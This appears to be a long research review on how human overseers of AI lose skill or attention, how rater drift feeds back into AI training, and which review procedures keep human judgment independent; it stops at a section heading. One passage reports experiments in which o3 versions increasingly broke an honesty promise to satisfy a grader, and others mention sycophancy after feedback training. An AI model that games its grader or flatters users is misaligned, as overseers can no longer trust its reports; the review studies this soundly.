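The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was active only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

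In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large.

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still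 31% lower. But they couldn't adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, and that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may therefore exaggerate its benefits. But the rate could also have fallen because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

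Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall toward the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large declines at the centers that started with the highest rates.

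The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

If the AI did cause the decline, lapsed attention is a more plausible explanation than forgetting. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when they had AI help. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors may be waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching, and could miss growths that the AI doesn't mark, which is where a human check is most needed.

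In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have redirected their effort. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing more of the bowel lining for the camera. They consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

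A larger study in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
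|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same before and after they used it. The experienced doctors' results barely changed from phase to phase.

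The Norwegian study weakens the case for lasting deskilling but doesn't refute the Polish finding. Its margin of error still allows for a fall of about five percentage points in the experienced doctors' detection rate. The AI hadn't improved their detection rate either, so they may never have relied on it much. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in Poland, detection of the more dangerous growths didn't decline. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill.

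A three-year study by Taishi Okumura and others, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may naturally improve over three years, which could hide some deskilling. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, finds the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

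*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Skills that people stop using for years

Clearer evidence of forgetting comes from people who had gone much longer without practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

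Lapsed attention can't easily explain this, because the accountants knew they had to do the work themselves and didn't know how. But remembering how to do a task is different from noticing that a machine has done it wrong. An accountant who has forgotten the steps for closing the books might still see that a total is implausible.

The baseball umpires whose accuracy dropped after they lost automated help offer a closer parallel, because their job is to judge.

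### Engineers who never learned the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them professional or freelance developers, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write both programs correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

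According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The average programmer in the AI group scored at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

The quiz covered the concepts behind the library, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors). Shen and Tamkin chose these because people need them to supervise AI-written code. The gap was largest on debugging, probably because programmers without AI ran into more errors and got practice fixing them. The researchers had not originally planned to compare question types, so this result needs confirmation.

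The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
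| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Programmers who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Those who left the debugging to the AI scored lowest. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who were struggling may have asked it to fix more of their code, in which case the difficulty they were already having would partly explain their low scores.

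The trial measured how much people new to the library learned in about an hour, so it doesn't show that AI makes experienced engineers forget what they know. It is more relevant to recruits who learn a job with AI from the start and then have to check the AI's work.

Practice without AI, an obvious remedy, may also be hard to enforce. In the first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot after a stricter warning.

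### When AI help teaches people something

The kind of help AI gives seems to matter a great deal. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomized experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics. One group had an ordinary chatbot that could supply answers, another had an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problems, and a control group had no AI.

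During practice, students who used the chatbot scored 48% higher than a control group without AI, and those who used the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

This is stronger evidence than the screen recordings that the form of help affects learning, because the students didn't choose their tool. Overseers are often in a similar position to the students with the chatbot. For example, a claims reviewer who opens a case marked "fraudulent" has the answer before doing any of the work.

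Newer trials have found opposite effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. In trials by Liu and others with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 34th.

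The two results may contradict each other less than they seem to. In the first, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while in the second, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The researchers made both comparisons after the fact, among people who had chosen how to use the AI, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the comparison of screen recordings.

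Workers can also retain what an AI teaches them. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents who saw an AI's suggested replies during live conversations. With the AI, they resolved 15% more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the system was temporarily unavailable, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains.

Support agents learned from the AI's suggestions, perhaps because they could edit them and see how customers reacted. Many overseers get much less feedback. A content moderator who approves an AI's decision, for example, may never hear whether it was right. The support study also measured how fast people resolved issues, and a novice who has learned good replies from an AI may be no better at noticing a bad one.

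### Approval fatigue

The approval fatigue among users of coding agents suggests that people who supervise AI agents can lose focus long before they lose any skill. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced developers come to assume code is correct if it passes its automated tests, and become "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

Bainbridge described the same distance in control rooms, where manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time for this. A developer who has paid little attention to an agent's first 40 steps likewise has to judge the next one without knowing what led to it. Even a developer who can usually recognize dangerous commands may miss one that is dangerous because of those earlier steps.

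A high approval rate isn't enough to show that users are fatigued. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and one is harmful. A careful user rejects the harmful request and approves the other 199, or 99.5%. A user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Someone who rejects one request at random also approves 99.5%, but will almost always let the harmful one through. To measure fatigue, an employer would have to know which requests were harmful and whether users caught fewer of them as the day went on.

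The example also shows why better agents could be harder to supervise. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the user will see one about every 50 days. Bainbridge similarly suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks and training them to recognize signs of fatigue. These measures might restore attention, but they wouldn't help someone who had never learned to read the code.

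### Is checking a separate skill?

Losing the ability to do a task may not matter if overseers only need to check it. An editor can find the flaws in a novel without being able to write one. Margondai and colleagues argue that as AI takes over more tasks, people should move toward specifying what they want and checking the results. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' problem-solving, so handing over part of a task doesn't always weaken the skills needed for the rest.

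Training can teach some kinds of checking directly. Bainbridge cites research showing that simple pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognize certain faults. But practice with known faults did not prepare them for unfamiliar ones, so she recommended teaching general strategies for working out what has gone wrong. People who oversee AI need such strategies too, since a new model may make mistakes that their training didn't cover.

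Research on pilots suggests that the skill of checking a task is partly separate from the skill of doing it, and that people can lose it. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves manual flying skills largely intact but does more damage to pilots' ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, however, cite a study in which heavy use of automation reduced manual skill as well. If automation mainly weakens diagnosis, then watching a machine that usually works isn't enough practice in checking it.

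Similarly, programmers in the coding trial who worked without AI did better at debugging, probably because they had made mistakes and fixed them. People may therefore have to do some of the work to learn how it goes wrong, even if their eventual job is only to check it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals maintain both vigilance without AI and good judgment about when to trust it.

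Bainbridge also identified a limit that training can't remove. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more factors, the operator can't check each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. An insurance reviewer can't recalculate a fraud score that combines hundreds of variables, but can phone the garage that supposedly repaired the car. This kind of checking depends more on having time to look for other evidence than on matching the machine's skill.

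### Adapting to help and adapting to a score

The people in these studies adapted to having help, and none of the studies tested whether a metric can cause deskilling by pushing people toward a tool. The coding trial hints at how this could happen. Everyone was told to work as fast as they could, and the fastest approach was to have the AI write everything. People who did this finished 4.5 minutes sooner than those who had it write code and then asked about it, but they scored 39% on the quiz instead of 86%. A manager who ranked programmers by speed would have favored the group that learned less. But the people who used the slowest approach scored lowest, and those who asked only about concepts took just 2.5 minutes longer than the fastest group. Each group was very small, so these differences are only suggestive.

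Few of the studies measured whether people could catch an AI's mistakes. The Polish researchers counted adenomas, and the school experiment used an ordinary exam. The debugging questions came closest, but they tested people on errors in code, not on whether they would notice such errors while supervising an AI.

Most studies that gave people a faulty AI tested them in a single session. Tsipursky describes one with 758 knowledge workers, in which those who had the AI's help were less likely to solve a problem beyond its abilities. They hadn't necessarily lost any skill. People can also absorb an AI's biases and still be able to do the work.

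Metrics could also make deskilling harder to notice. A school that judged students by their practice scores would have seen a 48% improvement from the chatbot and missed the worse exam results. Budzyń and colleagues could look for a decline only because the AI was inactive on some days. A hospital that used it for every examination could not track its doctors' unaided detection rate, and the combined rate for doctors and AI could stay high even if the doctors' own skills declined.

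## Can shifts in human judgment feed back into AI training?

When developers train AI on overseers' verdicts, a decline in the overseers' judgment can make the next system worse too. For example, if the timer leads Amazon's video reviewers to mark doubtful items as successfully placed, the warehouse system will learn to do the same.

Shifts in human judgment could feed back into AI training in a loop. People's standards shift, perhaps because of a metric, tiredness or the AI output they see every day. Their ratings then shift too, and developers use those ratings to train or grade a model. The model's output in turn affects how people judge next time. There is some evidence for each step, but most of it comes from separate studies, few of which involve a metric.

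### A loop in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total, one of which ran most of the feedback loop. In that experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

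The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It labeled new sets "more sad" 65.3% of the time. Another 50 people did the task with the network. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, "more sad" made up 56.3% of their first answers on average and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. The average rise was 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. People gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had picked up its general tendency rather than copying individual answers.

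The bias didn't spread in the same way between people. When participants worked with other people's answers, their own rate hardly changed (50.6% before and 51.5% during). They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements with a person, compared with 33% with the network.

This was partly because the network was more biased than people, and partly because participants treated an AI's answers differently from a person's. The rate reached only 55.3% in the last block when the researchers said that the network's answers came from a person, and it reached 54.6% when they said that people's answers came from an AI.

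In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points increased their own overestimation from 0.6 points to 2.7. Working with an algorithm that was always correct cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. When 50 other people worked only with the accurate algorithm, and for longer, their average error fell by 3.6 points. Contact with an accurate AI can therefore improve an overseer's judgment.

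Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had equally large effects. Asking raters is therefore a poor way to find out whether an AI has affected their judgment.

Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the bias lasts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment with 199 people in which those who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was gone.

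### When the bias grows and when it fades

The network exaggerated the bias in its training data because those data were noisy. People had labelled only 63% of the sets correctly, so the network could improve its predictions by defaulting to "more sad" in uncertain cases. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on other labels. When the labels were correct except for an extra 3% marked "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random with the same 3-point bias, it classified every set as "more sad".

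Whether a bias grows over many rounds depends on two numbers. Call k the network's bias divided by the bias in its training labels, and a the share of the network's bias that people absorb. If people's bias is b in one round, in the next it will be about:

b_next = k · a · b

The bias grows if k · a is greater than 1 and fades if it is less than 1. In the faces experiment, k was about 5 (15.3 points divided by 3.1) and a was about 0.42 (a rise of 6.4 points divided by 15.3). Their product is about 2.1, so one round roughly doubled people's bias. With the nearly correct labels, k was 1. If people absorbed the same share of the bias, a 3-point bias would fall to about 1.3 points after one round and 0.5 after two.

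This is an extrapolation, because no one in the experiment trained a second network on the third group's answers. The doubling also couldn't continue for long, since the network's bias can't exceed 50 points. But the extrapolation suggests that metrics could do harm without making anyone's judgment more biased. For example, a time limit that makes ratings noisier could lead a model to exaggerate a small bias that was already there.

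### How raters' standards move

Raters can also change their standards in response to a model's outputs without being shown its verdicts. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models grade the outputs of a model that picked out names, such as those of companies, from tweets. The participants worked out the criteria they needed for grading by grading the outputs.

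Some of the drift came from new criteria that participants added when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes. But they also reinterpreted old criteria to fit what the model did. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

The second kind of drift is more worrying for oversight, because people who adjust their standard to match the model's outputs can't use it to detect a fault the model always has. A study of nine people in one session can show that this happens but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since new outputs would keep changing them.

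Trying to be consistent can also distort ratings. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad. An employer who scored raters on consistency would encourage this.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for drift over a longer period. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers saw six ideas from an AI system and one written by a person. The human idea was the same both times, but the researchers weren't told this. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the system's automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas.

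| Change in average rating (scale of 0 to 10) | Points |
|---|---|
| AI ideas, before correction | +0.29 |
| Unchanged human idea | +0.44 |
| AI ideas, after subtracting the change in the human idea | −0.16 |

The apparent gain disappeared once the developers adjusted for the shift in ratings of the unchanged idea. Without that idea, they would probably have concluded that tuning had improved their system.

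The study is weaker evidence that standards rose or fell for everyone. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.44-point rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. The interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement is still possible. The study shows more clearly that individuals were inconsistent. The correlation between a person's two ratings of the same idea was only about 0.59, and a person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently call it a real change.

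The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria did not detectably change between the first and second waves. Participants may have become more lenient, more familiar with the form, or more impressed by the human idea after reading AI ideas that they generally rated lower. The study couldn't separate these explanations.

### People who know they are training an AI

Raters may also behave differently because they know a model will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6.

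Participants who thought their choices would train an AI held out for fair splits more often, even though it cost them money. They did so whether or not they could benefit from a fairer AI. WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes an earlier study of 213 people by the same team, in which the effect remained when the researchers said that nobody in the study would play against the AI.

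Participants who had trained an AI also kept playing in the new way when they came back and were told that their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. It resembles internalization because people kept to a standard after the reason for it had gone, but nobody had scored them. Their motives are also unclear. Kool told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

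Training a model changed how these participants made decisions before any model had reached them. Their data would mislead a developer who wants a model to reflect how people ordinarily decide, though a developer who wants the model to be fair might prefer these participants.

### What a model learns from shifted ratings

Adding raters, like adding reviewers to a panel, doesn't remove a shift that they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show how such a shift could enter training, using the standard model of how people choose between two chatbot answers. They write the probability that a rater in state s, such as tired or alert, prefers answer y to answer y′ as:

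p_s(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s))

Here r is how good the answer seems to a rater in that state, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The reward model learns from raters' choices without information about their state, so it fits the average over the states in the data.

Suppose alert raters prefer a careful answer to a confident, simplified one 60% of the time, but tired raters prefer it only 30% of the time. If 40% of the ratings come from tired raters, the careful answer wins 48% of comparisons overall (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30%). The reward model then scores the simplified answer slightly higher, and training pushes the chatbot toward it. Collecting a million more ratings under the same conditions would only make the 48% estimate more precise.

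Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test and note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in a particular direction, which suggests that unreliable ratings don't simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These results don't show why those annotators were inconsistent.

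Developers might not notice when bad labels damage a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on it. With 10% of labels reversed, a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving with about 16% of labels reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Errors on close calls did the most harm. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

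Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random. Yet the score it gave its chosen answer kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a team watching only that score would have seen what looked like steady progress.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose the problem either. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. Their original choices may still have been sound, but their explanations were poor evidence of how they had chosen.

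### Training on tired approvals

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this reasoning to AI agents that ask their users for permission. An alert user may withhold approval while examining a plan, but a tired one may accept any fluent explanation. If a developer counts approvals from both as successes, training will favor whatever tired users accept, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Those features make it harder for the next user to stay alert, so later approvals contain even less information. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this can happen without any developer intending it. It can happen whenever approval no longer shows that someone has examined the action.

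They call the loop "potential", and only parts of it have direct support. Users of coding agents report approval fatigue. People also reward some qualities that weaken their judgment. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and others, in which flattering AI answers made people trust and prefer the AI more, but also made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Training on approval has also made a model too eager to agree with users. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4o, which changed in this way after updates based on user feedback.

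Approvals from tired users in particular may push agents toward output that is easy to approve, and that output may then make users less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing this conjecture by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue. They also want developers to check approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent.

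*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) supports a related claim, that training can teach a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. What a model's developers want and what its grader rewards usually call for the same behavior, so the researchers had to make them conflict.

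The researchers trained two copies of the same model version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
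|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so later in training the model's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about its grader. The researchers also tested an open OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its tendency to follow the grader's supposed preferences on coding style was more than twice as strong as the original model's.

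Højmark and colleagues used software rather than a person as the grader, and they wrote the documents about its preferences themselves. Their result therefore supports one step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument but not the whole feedback loop. A model that can learn what an automated grader rewards might also learn what a hurried person tends to approve, but Højmark and colleagues didn't test that.

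Punishing bad behavior more severely may not make up for poor judgment. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population of AI systems whose survival depends partly on how people evaluate them. When evaluation is imperfect, weak penalties don't discourage harmful behavior, and very strong ones can favor systems that only appear to comply. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions.

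There is little evidence of the complete loop outside the laboratory. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them, and then learn from the results. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions, which is consistent with the loop. But a new release can also change who uses a model and what they use it for, which could also explain the drops, and the study acknowledges that nobody has established the mechanism.

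### Drift or learning?

Raters who change their standards may simply be learning. Shankar and colleagues compare this criteria drift to teachers revising a grading rubric after seeing students' common mistakes. A teacher who discovers that a question was ambiguous should change the rubric and regrade the earlier papers.

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, build this kind of revision into a tool for people who write instructions for language models. Users mark a wrong answer, explain what is wrong with it and label similar cases, then use these to revise the instructions. In a study of 16 people, participants wrote more specific instructions with this tool than with a simpler one, and the model's behavior matched their intentions better. But that match can't show whether their intentions had themselves drifted toward what the model does. The tool does keep every labelled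 case, so a team could look back and see where its standards had changed.

An unchanged control item, like the human idea in Zhang and colleagues' study, shows whether ratings have moved when the thing rated has not. It can't show why. For that, researchers need a second panel of people who rate the same item at the same times without exposure to the AI. The effect of exposure is then:

(change among exposed raters) − (change among unexposed raters)

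Glickman and Sharot used this design with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They first asked people which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Some people then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, while a control group saw abstract patterns. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the first group and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the control group. The estimated effect of the pictures is 5.8 − (−1.1), or about 7 percentage points.

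Even this comparison doesn't show whether exposure made people better or worse judges; that requires cases with known answers. The table shows how the checks work together when exposed raters start to score an unchanged item higher.

| Unexposed panel's rating of the same item | Exposed raters' accuracy on known cases, relative to the panel's | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises equally | No different | Familiarity with the task, or a wider change in opinion |
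| Stays the same | Improves | Learning from the AI |
| Stays the same | Gets worse | Absorbing the AI's errors |
| Stays the same | No different | A more lenient standard, which may or may not be justified |

If ratings vary as much as they did at Duke, these checks would need about 200 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.44-point drift with one control item. Using several control items would help, and would also make it harder for raters to remember their earlier scores.

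The last row of the table is the hardest to resolve, and many judgments about chatbot answers belong there because they have no known correct answer. The two professionals who first required all items to be proper nouns, then only most, may have realized that their first rule was stricter than the product needed, or they may have lowered it to what the model could manage. An unexposed panel that still prefers the strict rule could be protecting a good standard or could lack their experience. Giving the panel the two professionals' reasons without the model's outputs could help distinguish these explanations. If the reasons alone persuade the panel, the change is more likely to be learning.

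## Which review procedures keep a person's judgment separate from the machine's?

Comparing overseers with an unexposed panel shows whether their judgment has changed, but by then they may have approved thousands of cases. An employer can also design the review process to give the machine less chance to influence reviewers, or to detect lapses sooner.

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support people who oversee AI agents. Some slow the user down at important moments, for example by asking what evidence would change their mind. Others limit what an agent may do without approval, train reviewers, monitor how carefully they review, or schedule breaks. The rest concern the job, such as choosing reviewers who have the right expertise and don't benefit from approving the output. Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these ideas from research on older kinds of automation and added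 a few of their own, but they didn't test any on AI agents. The best evidence comes from medicine, airport security and aviation.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A machine's verdict can be hard to ignore once a reviewer has seen it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. About 80% of their ratings were right when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the figure was 20% for the least experienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced.

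In pre-commitment, reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's, so the employer has one verdict on each case that the machine's answer couldn't have affected. It also works against information loss, because reviewers have to look at the case before recording a verdict. It relieves conformity pressure only if nobody scores the first verdict on whether it matches the machine's. Otherwise, reviewers would try to guess the machine's verdict.

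Having reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer does little to stop them from internalizing its bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people gave their first answers before they saw the network's, and those answers still drifted toward the network's bias.

Pre-commitment is one example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Most received suggestions from a simulated AI that picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

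| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success on the meals the AI got wrong, although these people still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a delay.

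Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because people also rejected more good advice. Judging from the figures, their success on the meals the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes this as a drawback of forcing. The tradeoff may be worthwhile for an overseer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, but less so for someone who just wants good advice.

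People also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with the systems they liked and trusted less. A company that chose its review software by user satisfaction could easily pick one that makes errors harder to catch. Forcing also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the reviewers who most need it may benefit less than others.

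Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for people reviewing the work of something closer to an AI agent. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. People who had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who had to imagine changing one of its steps accepted the most. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. Participants rated the prompt to imagine a change as more helpful, so their opinions were again a poor guide to how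 well a prompt worked.

Professionals may respond differently from online participants. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had to make a provisional diagnosis first. Deciding first therefore reduced the AI's influence a little, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

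The radiologists who committed to a diagnosis first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate. This is a common way for pre-commitment to fail, since people tend to defend an answer they have written down.

A person's judgment can also influence the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which some clinicians diagnosed a case and then pasted it into an AI system along with their own answers. The researchers had told the AI to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but its diagnoses fully overlapped with the clinician's in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. A clinician who takes this agreement as confirmation is partly relying on their own opinion. Employers can prevent this by sending the AI the case without the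 reviewer's answer.

In the same trial, overall scores were similar whether the clinician or the AI went first, but clinicians who went first did 9 percentage points worse on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's opinion first. Among participants who followed the instructions, clinicians who went first also took about 15% longer per case.

### Blind double reading

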